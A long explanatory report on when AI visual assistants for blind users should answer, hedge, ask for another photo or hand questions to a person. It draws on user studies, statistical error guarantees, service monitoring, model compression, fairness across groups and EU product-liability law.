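Suppose a new photo has an even chance of being clear (q = 0.5) and a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. With GPT-4.1's figures, answering from a clear photo scores 0.985 − 10 × 0.015, or about 0.84. Answering from a flawed photo would score far below zero, so it is better to abstain, which scores 0. The assistant should ask for another photo if the burden of taking it is less than 0.42 of the value of a right answer. If a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good, the limit falls to about 0.24, because answering from the flawed photo is already better than abstaining.

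The chance of success also falls with each failure. A user whose first three photos were poor may be holding something that is hard to photograph, such as the soda that one person spent six minutes on. If q has fallen to 0.1, the limit in the medicine case is 0.08, and the assistant should offer something else. One participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues compared getting all the information through repeated questions to "pulling teeth".

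Directions also have to suit the object. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test by Granquist and colleagues in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reading camera, recognised every word on printed material such as magazines but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Current software should do better, but a label that wraps round a bottle never faces the camera all at once, so the assistant should tell the user to rotate the bottle and keep the phone still. Similarly, two diary participants wanted the assistant to notice that a receipt was upside down and tell them to turn it without moving the phone.

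### Giving only part of the answer

When an assistant gives a partial answer, people may take what it leaves out as a "no". The best evidence is from *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read real cases of patients in hospital with acute breathing problems. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment.

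Every clinician first handled three cases without AI. In the next six, one group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw only some of them, and in place of each withheld prediction read that the model "defers to you". The system withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones. These are the results for the conditions on which the system would withhold its prediction:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Missed a treatment the patient needed | Gave a treatment the patient did not need |
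|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's mostly wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld, with message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the AI from prompting unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. The overall drop from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, although the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

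Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean that. Or the conditions the AI did mention may have come to mind more easily. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had, so people may be able to learn what an abstention means. But the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, so experience may not be the cause.

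These were sighted professionals with a full case file, and a blind shopper has less information. If the shopper asks about allergens and the last line of the ingredients is hidden under a fold, "It contains wheat, milk and soya" is accurate but incomplete, and someone allergic to nuts could easily conclude that the food is safe. The assistant should say what it can't read and how that affects the user's concern: "I can read wheat, milk and soya, but part of the list is hidden, so I can't tell you whether it contains nuts."

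### Whether to offer a guess

Some users object when selective prediction withholds doubtful answers. One diary participant wanted VisionPal to say that it couldn't be too sure but "based on what I see, this is probably...". Another complained that it wouldn't determine emotion, gender or eye colour, and wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats". Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues included both requests in their recommendations.

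These requests give limited support for guessing. Two of 20 participants made them, and the second was mostly complaining about refusals that probably came from a content rule. Neither asked for a guess at a dose. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people using conversational assistants, found that participants were content with short answers about low-stakes objects but asked sighted people for help with medication. The same person may well want a guess about a shirt but not about a pill.

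A marked guess is useful only if people treat it differently from an ordinary answer. In the caption experiments by MacLeod and colleagues, people still believed captions that began with an admission of doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a newer experiment with 210 people, which suggests that the content of the warning matters. Participants read an exchange in which a "worker" responded to an instruction to place a puzzle piece, and rated how likely the response was to be correct. The last column below is the average rating of correct responses minus that of wrong ones, so a higher number means people were better at telling them apart.

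| What participants had to go on | Perceived correctness (0–100) | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reply | 77.6 | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| Reply with a description | 67.3 | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged reply | 56.1 | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| View of the puzzle board | 53.7 | 83.3 | 26.6 |
| "Self-hedged" reply | 61.5 | 56.6 | 8.8 |

With the hedged replies, people could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw the board. The self-hedged replies helped much less, though they sounded just as unsure. A hedge on every answer lowers trust in good and bad answers alike. The description alone, without any hedging, gave more than half of the improvement. For the pill bottle, "I can see 25, with glare just in front of it" may be more useful than "I'm fairly sure it's 25". The experiment didn't involve blind users or speech, so a service should test this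 before relying on it.

Hedging some answers also makes the others sound more certain. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025), one blind participant judged a description of a graph to be very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although the models had made many factual errors about that image. If an assistant hedges only when the model happens to produce a cautious phrase, users will be falsely reassured by the rest. The hedge should depend on a confidence score that the developer has tested.

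#### Showing several answers

Chen and colleagues also tried to convey doubt by letting users hear where several descriptions disagreed. They collected nine descriptions of each image, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fifteen blind participants, some with light perception, then looked for unreliable claims in three formats: a single description, a list of all nine, and an automatic summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed. Each participant did this for three images in each format. The counts below leave out comments about matters of opinion.

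| | One description | List of nine | Summary of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rightly flagged as wrong or unverifiable | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Correct claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1–7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants correctly flagged about five times as many claims when given the summary as when given one description. False alarms also rose, but they made up a smaller share of the flags, 13% compared with 22%.

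The fivefold increase exaggerates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. The study doesn't report what share of the errors people caught in each format. Chen and colleagues also chose difficult images and asked participants to look for problems, which people don't usually do during everyday tasks such as making dinner. The fall in perceived reliability was appropriate for those images, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would still trust a set of descriptions that were all correct.

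Even so, disagreement shows users which detail is in doubt and what the alternatives are, which "I'm 70% sure" doesn't. When the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, one participant pointed out that anyone holding it could tell. Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best, and 13 found the full list too much to take in through a screen reader. They were divided on how to hear the level of support, which makes it a good candidate for a user setting. Five preferred the names of the models, four preferred percentages, two preferred words such as "well-supported", and four preferred not to hear it.

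#### How a guess affects the person who checks it

An experiment with wildlife photos shows that a guess can do harm even when people know it is doubtful. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether there was an animal in each of 80 photos that an AI was too uncertain to classify. With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. When they were told only that the AI had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9%, perhaps because they realised the photo was difficult and looked harder. The published averages imply that accuracy was about 59% when people saw both this message and the AI's guess, and about 56% when they saw the guess alone.

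The AI's guesses on these photos were right exactly half the time. Compared with no message, a correct guess shown alone raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would hold for other tasks, and their participants could look at the photo, which a blind user can't. A guess that is usually right has some value to someone with no other evidence, but that person may also be more likely to follow a wrong guess, since participants followed the AI more when they were unsure.

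On balance, an assistant should offer a guess when a mistake would do little harm or the user can easily check it. For example, it can say "probably the tomato soup" to a cook who is about to open the can and smell it. For the levothyroxine, it should not pick one strength. If the user asks again, it can say that the label could read 25 or 125 and that it can't tell which. This gives the user more information than a bare refusal to guess, and a precise question to ask someone else.

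### Handing the question to a person

The right person to ask depends on what information is missing. A pharmacist can look up the prescription over the phone, so glare on the bottle doesn't matter. But if the user has an old bottle of one strength and a new bottle of another, the pharmacist's records won't show which one the user is holding, and the user needs somebody who can see it.

People already use live calls to volunteers or paid interpreters for this purpose and many others. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a study of 10,022 Aira calls in which people used the service for tasks including reading, shopping and social events. Disability World notes that users can now call a volunteer through ordinary-looking sunglasses, which leaves both hands free to turn the bottle.

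Delay and cost limit how often a service can hand a question to a person. The delays that Bigham and colleagues measured in 2010 were for photos sent to online workers, so they are a poor guide to how long a live call takes to connect today. Staffing is easier to estimate. If a service receives 10,000 questions a day and hands off one in ten, and each call takes three minutes, it needs 50 hours of helpers' time a day. A provider that pays its helpers has to charge for the calls or ration them, and one that relies on volunteers has to recruit them. It makes sense to offer a call automatically only for questions about medicines, money and safety, and to let users ask for a person whenever they like.

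The user should also decide who sees the photo. A pill bottle carries the patient's name and reveals a medical condition. Before it connects a call, the assistant should mention any charge, the likely wait and what the helper will see: "A volunteer can help in about two minutes, free of charge. They'll see your name on the label. Shall I call?" It shouldn't forward the photo without asking just because its confidence is low.

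The wildlife experiment also suggests that the helper should know the assistant couldn't read the strength but shouldn't see its guess. A helper who expects to see 25 may read a blurred label as 25, and the user would then mistake the repeated error for independent confirmation.

### Advice that a blind person can use

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues draw on the diary study and earlier research to propose nine behaviours for visual assistants. The examples here are shortened from theirs.

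| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral, factual language | Call the food a slice of pepperoni pizza without adding that it looks delicious |
| Agreed ways of communicating | Ask whether the user prefers one sentence or several |
| Attention to the user's goal | Ask what help the user wants in the kitchen |
| Camera guidance | Ask the user to turn a can slowly until a sound plays |
| Best effort on everything relevant | Identify a chocolate cake and add a caution about allergens |
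| Awareness of the situation | Switch to hands-free listening while the user is eating |
| Privacy protection | Warn that an address is in view and explain how to keep it out of the picture |
| Openness about uncertainty | Express moderate confidence that fruit is ripe and suggest checking its softness and smell |
| Hand-off | Admit to having no manual for a device and suggest a specialist or the manufacturer's website |

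The study did not test an assistant that behaves this way, so these are informed proposals. Some of them also conflict, because an assistant that makes its best effort on everything relevant will say more than one that leaves things out to focus on the user's goal.

The fruit example is a good model for an abstention because the user can check softness and smell without sight. The cake example is a poor model because its full wording includes advice to check the nutritional label for allergens, and a blind user can't read the label. They would have to find the packet, photograph it and ask the same assistant. "If you have the box, show me the ingredients" would be more useful. The hand-off example has a similar weakness because the user still has to do the searching.

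Advice tailored to blind users can still be wrong. One diary participant asked VisionPal to explain, as if to a blind person, how to change a printer's ink cartridge. The explanation was detailed, but it described braille markings that the printer didn't have. A developer who instructs a model to give non-visual directions should check that it doesn't invent tactile features.

Long answers, like those in the University of Maryland study of Be My AI that Mirchandani reports, can also hide an abstention. Someone who asks for the strength of their tablets might hear about an orange bottle with a white cap and a printed label, without being told that the answer doesn't include the strength. One of Chen and colleagues' participants complained that a description of a medicine left out the dosage and ingredients, which were "actually what I want". An assistant could check its draft reply for the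 requested detail and, if the detail is missing, begin by saying so.

### Why silence is unsafe in live navigation

When users ask about a label and hear nothing, they know that something has gone wrong. But someone walking with a live assistant may take silence to mean that the path is clear, when the assistant could equally have missed an obstacle, been unsure about one, lost its connection or had its camera covered by a sleeve.

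Obstacles are a serious problem even without AI. *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* cites a survey of more than 300 blind and visually impaired people in which 13% reported head injuries at least once a month and 7% reported falling that often.

Applying an ordinary abstention threshold to warnings would increase the number of obstacles that users approach without warning. Suppose a route has 100 obstacles. The assistant detects 90 of them, but its confidence clears the threshold for only 60. If it says nothing about the other 30, the user approaches 40 obstacles without warning, including the 10 that the assistant missed.

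In this setting, silence works as the answer "clear", and that answer needs a threshold of its own. If p is the chance that there is an obstacle ahead, h the harm of walking into it and w the nuisance of a false warning, the assistant should warn when

$$p>\frac{w}{w+h}$$

If a collision is 50 times as bad as a false warning, the assistant should warn whenever the chance of an obstacle is above about 2%. It may need to be 80% sure before it calls the obstacle a bicycle, but it can say "something ahead" when it is much less sure. Each false warning is worse if warnings come every few seconds, because users may start to ignore them or switch them off. *Less Is More* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a preliminary study with 15 visually impaired people that live assistance needs to respond quickly and demand little mental effort. Both requirements favour a short warning such as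 "something ahead" over a sentence that includes a percentage.

Commercial devices appear to handle this badly. According to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial systems lack "safety-first hazard interrupts", which would interrupt the device's speech to warn of a danger. Without them, a device could keep describing a shopfront and fail to mention the step in front of it. The systems also lack cues about how reliable each output is.

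In principle, a continuous signal can remove some of the ambiguity because the user notices when it stops. Mobilio, a phone application from Harvard engineers, guides users with personalised beeps. Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* describes early tests in which people with Mobilio and a cane walked faster and hit significantly fewer obstacles than people with Google Maps and a cane. Google Maps isn't designed to detect obstacles, so the comparison doesn't show how much the continuous sound contributed. Continuous sound can also mask traffic and footsteps, so a regular vibration may work better.

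Correcting users promptly seems to build their confidence as well. *Touvigation* (2026) tested continuous guidance for finding objects in unfamiliar rooms. One participant gained confidence when the system immediately caught a wrong turn, and another "dared to walk boldly" when its guidance kept matching the surroundings. The second reaction makes an unannounced failure dangerous, because the user is then moving faster and checking less.

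Google warns people not to rely on Guided Vision for navigation or obstacle detection, or as a replacement for a cane. But the mode describes the surroundings as the camera moves, and some people will walk while using it. A warning during set-up is easy to forget. If the phone's sensors detect that the user is walking, the assistant could briefly repeat that it isn't checking for obstacles.

A navigation assistant that loses its view should announce this immediately, with a distinct sound and a few words such as "Camera blocked, can't see ahead." It shouldn't automatically add "stop", because the user may be halfway across a road.

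## Setting and monitoring the error limit in a running service

To apply these findings to a live assistant, a provider groups questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do, sets an error limit for each group, and tests its thresholds on labelled questions from real users. The provider has to keep checking them after release, because both the photos and the model will change.

### Grouping questions by the cost of a mistake

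Suppose a service handles questions about the colour of clothes, allergens in food and doses of medicine. The table gives possible settings. As before, the penalty is the number of right answers needed to offset one wrong answer.

| Group | Penalty | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Limit on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing colour | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Food allergens | 100 | 99% | 1% |
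| Medicine dose | 100 | 99% | 1% |

Confidence scores are rarely perfectly calibrated, so the provider has to measure the error rate that each threshold produces. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, it could use the third column as its thresholds.

Even a 1% error limit may be too high for some allergen answers. A false "no nuts" could put the user in hospital, while a false "contains nuts" would only make them skip a snack. The provider could set a limit of 0.1% for "no nuts", but few services could collect enough data to test whether they meet it. It would be safer for the assistant to read out the ingredients and say whether it can see the whole list.

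The provider should group its test questions by their actual subject, not by how the assistant classified them. If the assistant mistakes a dose question for a colour question, it will apply the 50% threshold to a medicine label, and that error should count in the dose group's results.

### What a statistical guarantee promises

A low error rate in a small test may be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to allow for this when setting a threshold. The developer chooses a risk limit r* and a small probability δ. The method then uses a labelled sample S of m questions to find a selection function g for which

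$$\Pr_{S_m}\{R(f,g)>r^*\}<\delta$$

R is the true error rate on the questions that the system answers, including future ones. The probability comes from the random draw of the sample. With δ = 5%, if a provider repeated the whole procedure many times, fewer than 5% of the resulting thresholds would break the limit. The guarantee covers the average over the group, so it doesn't mean that a particular answer is 99% likely to be right, or that a user who takes unusually blurred photos will get the same error rate.

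If a provider fixes the threshold before the test and then gets 299 right answers with no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of n right answers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. With one error the provider needs 473 answers, and with two it needs 628. The 10% limit for colours needs 29 answers without an error.

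Only answered questions count towards the 299. With the best selection function that Whitehead and colleagues tested on it, CLIP-ViL could answer about 16% of questions at 1% risk. At that coverage, the provider needs about 1,870 labelled questions to expect 299 answered ones for each group with a 1% limit. About half of samples that size would fall short, so it would be wise to collect about 2,040. Newer models can answer more questions about everyday photos, but coverage on blind users' photos has been much lower, so 16% is not an especially pessimistic assumption.

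A service that receives 10,000 questions a day, 2% of them about doses, would gather 20 dose questions a day if one user in ten agreed to share photos. At that rate, collecting 1,870 would take about three months.

A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the provider would need a test with about 1,900 answered questions that allows up to 12 errors. At 16% coverage, that means labelling about 12,000 questions.

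Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many answered questions a provider needs to check an error limit. With a 10% limit and a true error rate of 5%, a single group needs 179 for an 80% chance of passing. If the provider wants 95% confidence that the limits for 50 groups all hold, each group needs 450, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%. The gap between the true error rate and the limit therefore affects the number of questions needed far more than the number of groups does, and a provider that narrowly fails may gain more from a better confidence score than from more labels.

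The method works well with enough data and a suitable task. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images to set a 1% error limit, with 99.9% confidence, for a model that sorts small pictures into ten classes. The model answered for 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

### Choosing the threshold on the same questions

A provider will usually want to try several thresholds and keep the one that lets the system answer the most questions within the error limit. But if it tries enough thresholds on the same sample, one may pass by luck. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) ran simulations with 200 labelled examples and a 5% limit, picking the loosest threshold whose observed error was within the limit. The true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. When they corrected for the number of thresholds tried,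 the true error rate never exceeded the limit, but the system answered fewer than 1% of the questions.

The correction divides δ among the thresholds that the provider might choose. For a 1% limit and 95% confidence, it has these effects:

| How the provider chooses the threshold | Answers needed without an error | Labelled questions at 16% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes it before the test | 299 | 1,870 |
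| Searches by halving the range | 546 | 3,410 |
| Considers every score in the sample | 1,185 | 7,400 |

The middle row uses Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, which tests the middle threshold in the range, keeps the more promising half and repeats. It divides δ by the number of steps, ⌈log₂ m⌉, which is 12 for a sample of this size. Their proof treats the thresholds as fixed, but each one after the first depends on the previous result, so 546 is best read as a minimum. The last row uses Zhou and Wang's stricter correction.

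*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid dividing δ. The provider lists its thresholds in advance from strictest to loosest, tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. It can then use the last threshold that passed. The provider should start at a threshold that it expects to let through several hundred answers. If the first threshold lets through only 100, it can't pass a test for a 1% error limit even if all 100 are right, and the procedure stops with no threshold approved.

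The simplest alternative is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and test it on another. This requires more questions in total, but it is easy to explain to an auditor and hard to get wrong.

Suppliers may not make clear whether they have applied a correction. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), which applies the same statistics to vision-language models' claims about images, describes both a corrected method and a "higher-coverage but uncertified practical variant". A provider buying a system with a promised error rate should ask which one it is getting.

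### When the guarantee stops applying

These guarantees apply only if future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. Experiments with unfamiliar questions have already shown that a threshold set on one kind of question can work badly on another, and a statistical certificate doesn't prevent this. Zhou and Wang tested corrected thresholds on simulated data, allowing for failure in 10% of trials. The thresholds failed in at most 1% of trials when the same groups appeared in the data used to set them and the data used to test them, but in 9% to 30% when the groups differed.

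The failures came from particular groups. In a test on detecting AI-generated images, the thresholds for a 20% limit never failed when the new images came from at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when they came from all three. Similarly, a threshold tested on American packaging may fail on Polish packaging. Zhou and Wang also tried the strictest threshold that any group needed. This nearly eliminated the failures, but at a 10% limit it cut coverage in the simulated data from 62% to 2%.

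A provider should therefore repeat the test when it changes the model or prompt, or launches in a new country. If it rents a model from another company, it should ask for a version that will not change, because an unannounced update could invalidate every threshold.

The provider can detect some changes without labels. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of decision models built on language models, tested detectors on cases where some correct answers became more common. Detectors based on the model's confidence or its internal representation of the input missed every such change, but a simple statistical test on the mix of the model's answers caught 95% to 99% of them. A visual assistant's provider could track how often the assistant says "contains nuts" and investigate a sudden change.

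Other changes are harder to detect because the inputs stay the same while the right answers change. For example, if a manufacturer adds nuts to a recipe but keeps the front of the packet the same, a model that answers from its knowledge of the brand will keep giving the old answer, which is now wrong. When Priye and colleagues simulated a 2.5% change of this type, 2,000 checks detected it only 11.3% of the time.

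### Finding errors that users do not report

Complaints are a poor measure of the error rate, because users can't report mistakes they don't notice. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind participants caught only half of the errors a prototype made in recognising food items, even after repeated attempts.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers in a month. If users notice half of them and report one in ten of those, the provider receives 50 complaints. If a new model makes the same number of errors but they are more plausible, users might notice only a quarter of them. Complaints would then fall to 25, which the provider could easily mistake for an improvement.

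It therefore needs other checks, which differ in what they find and whose privacy they affect.

| Check | What it finds | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Errors that users notice | Plausible errors | Small, because users choose what to send |
| Sighted review of consented photos | The error rate on real questions | Errors on photos that people won't share | Reviewers may see names, medicines or bank details |
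| Planted test photos | Faults after an update | Changes in what users photograph | None for users |

Of the three, only random review can estimate the error rate on real questions. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a paper on power grids, explains that if operators check a random sample of the current cases, their guarantee for that period holds however much conditions have changed since the previous period. A visual assistant's provider could do the same each week, but users would already have heard the answers by the time anyone checked them.

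For example, a service could review 100 of its answers about medication doses each week and investigate if three or more are wrong. At a normal error rate of 0.5%, this would cause a false alarm about once every 70 weeks. If the error rate rose to 2%, the alarm would take about three weeks on average. A service that gives 1,000 dose answers a week would have given about 60 wrong ones by then, so it also needs a quick way to warn the people who received them.

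The review sample must include answers given with high confidence, since these include the errors that the threshold let through. It should also include questions that the assistant declined, so that the provider can find needless abstentions and refusals. Reviewers should write down what they see in the image before reading the assistant's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. If nobody can read a medicine label, an answer that states a dose should count as wrong.

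Requiring consent makes the sample less representative. People may share a photo of a shirt but not a prescription, so the provider will have the least data on the photos it most needs to audit. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend telling users plainly how a company uses their data, giving them easy-to-find controls, and keeping sensitive material out of training data by default. A provider could ask for permission to audit photos separately from permission to train on them, since some users will agree only to the first. It could also blur names and addresses before review, after checking that the blurring doesn't hide medication doses.

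Planted photos avoid the privacy problem because staff photograph their own products. Staff also know the right answer even when the photo hides it. In the earlier levothyroxine example, a reviewer who sees only the photo can't tell whether glare covers a 1, but the person holding the bottle can. The provider can run the same photos through the live service every day and catch a faulty update within hours. It should replace some of the photos regularly, or its developers may tune the system to that set.

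### Running the model on the phone

A model that runs on the user's phone can read a bank statement without sending it to a company, which Hanuschock and Silverman recommend as an option. A large model usually has to be compressed to fit on a phone. One method, quantization, stores parameters with fewer bits. In *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2026) measured how quantization affects abstention in two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. The table gives their results on VQA v2 with the better of two compression methods.

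| Bits per parameter | Idefics3: accuracy | Idefics3: C@1%, own probability | Idefics3: C@1%, Selector | Qwen2-VL: accuracy | Qwen2-VL: C@1%, own probability | Qwen2-VL: C@1%, Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 79.3% | 23.6% | 36.3% | 83.0% | 42.6% | 46.4% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 23.9% | 36.4% | 83.0% | 42.6% | 45.9% |
| 4 | 78.1% | 18.0% | 32.9% | 82.5% | 41.1% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 7.2% | 19.7% | 81.2% | 37.7% | 40.8% |

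Compressing the models to eight bits made almost no difference. Compressing Idefics3 to four bits cut memory use by about 75% and accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the model lost nearly a quarter of its coverage at 1% risk. The other compression method did worse. At three bits, it lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy by three percentage points but halved its coverage, from 42.6% to 21.2%.

With the Selector, the small network that predicts whether an answer is right, Idefics3 compressed to four bits could answer more questions at 1% risk than the full model could using its own probabilities. But as Kurz and colleagues replaced more of the VQA v2 questions with blind people's questions from VizWiz, coverage still collapsed, though later than it did without the Selector.

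Each compressed version needs its own thresholds and its own test. Private processing also makes monitoring harder, because the provider receives only the photos users choose to send. It would have to rely more on planted photos, run on the same phones its users own.

### Unequal effects across groups

A service can meet its overall error limit while some users get much less reliable answers, and abstention can widen the gap. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). In each dataset, models had learned a shortcut that worked for most examples but failed for some groups. For example, a model could learn to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays by looking for the tube doctors use to drain it. It would then tend to miss the fluid in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

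When models answered only the half of the MultiNLI sentence pairs they were most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, widening the gap from 12 to 20 points. On a collection of celebrity photos labelled by hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more. Within that group, the model was wrong more often when it was more confident, so raising the confidence threshold removed right answers faster than wrong ones.

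A visual assistant could develop similar shortcuts. If it recognises soups by the colours of a well-known brand, it may confidently misidentify a supermarket's own soup in a similar can. One person in Hanuschock and Silverman's survey complained that barcode readers sometimes fail on packages from discount shops such as Aldi. A provider that looks only at average performance may overlook both problems, and people on low incomes may be the most affected.

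Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy, which is to train the model to be similarly accurate across groups before it abstains. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires the developer to know which group each example belongs to. A provider can start by grouping photos by the language on the packet, the shop's brand or the type of blur, without asking users about their income or ethnicity.

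Checking more groups separately requires more labels. Under the conditions Priye and colleagues used, five groups need 287 answered questions each, or 1,435 in total, and 50 groups need 22,500 in total. Merging groups reduces this number, but Priye and colleagues warn against merging on statistical grounds alone, because this can combine categories that a service must keep separate. A sensible compromise is to set formal limits for a few groups and monitor the rest for large differences in coverage and error.

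### What the law requires

EU law sets no specific error limit for visual assistants. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, including requirements on accuracy and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. A regulation that the law firm Cooley says extends deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

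An assistant that reads labels and names colours doesn't obviously belong to any of those fields. A feature that infers people's emotions might, since the Act treats emotion recognition as part of biometrics. Some assistants could also count as medical devices, because the EU's definition includes products intended to compensate for a disability. A provider should check how the law classifies its product. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which may help with audits for unequal treatment.

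Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required products and services such as smartphones, online shops and consumer banking to be accessible. It doesn't limit how often an AI description can be wrong, but it may reduce the need for such descriptions, because a blind customer who can read a bank statement in an accessible app doesn't have to photograph a paper one.

Product liability is more directly relevant to wrong answers. EU countries must write Directive 2024/2853 into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries without proof of fault, but not for lost money. The directive covers software generally, so the same should hold for a visual assistant, even one built on another company's model. An injured user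 would still have to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. A user injured by taking a wrong dose might have a claim, but one fined because of a misread tax form would need another legal route.

The EU planned a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps and the calls for a new proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules. For now, claims for purely financial losses depend mainly on national law.

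### Whether a disclaimer can replace abstention

Many providers rely on general warnings, such as Google's advice not to use Guided Vision for navigation, but people often disregard them. In a survey by Garg and colleagues, nearly half of respondents mostly or always used AI alone to read medication labels, despite warnings from several tools.

A general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it can't help a user tell them apart. Suppose users ask 100 questions about doses and the assistant would get 90 right. Ignoring the warning exposes them to ten wrong doses, while obeying it avoids those errors but also loses the 90 right answers. A selective assistant might answer 60 of the questions with one error and explain why it can't answer the rest, so users would know which labels to take to a pharmacist.

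Abstention can't fully replace warnings, because no confidence score catches every error. Before relying on an assistant, a user should know that nobody has tested it for detecting traffic. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers set realistic expectations about transport safety and medical information.

A provider that warns people not to use its assistant for medicine doses, but lets it read out any dose they ask about, leaves them to decide whether to rely on an answer they can't check. The warning may not protect the provider in court. Under the new directive, a company can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. Courts will consider a product's instructions, but also how people can reasonably be expected to use it and the needs of its intended users. Because so many users rely on AI alone to read medicine labels, a provider will find it hard to argue that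 it could not have expected this use.
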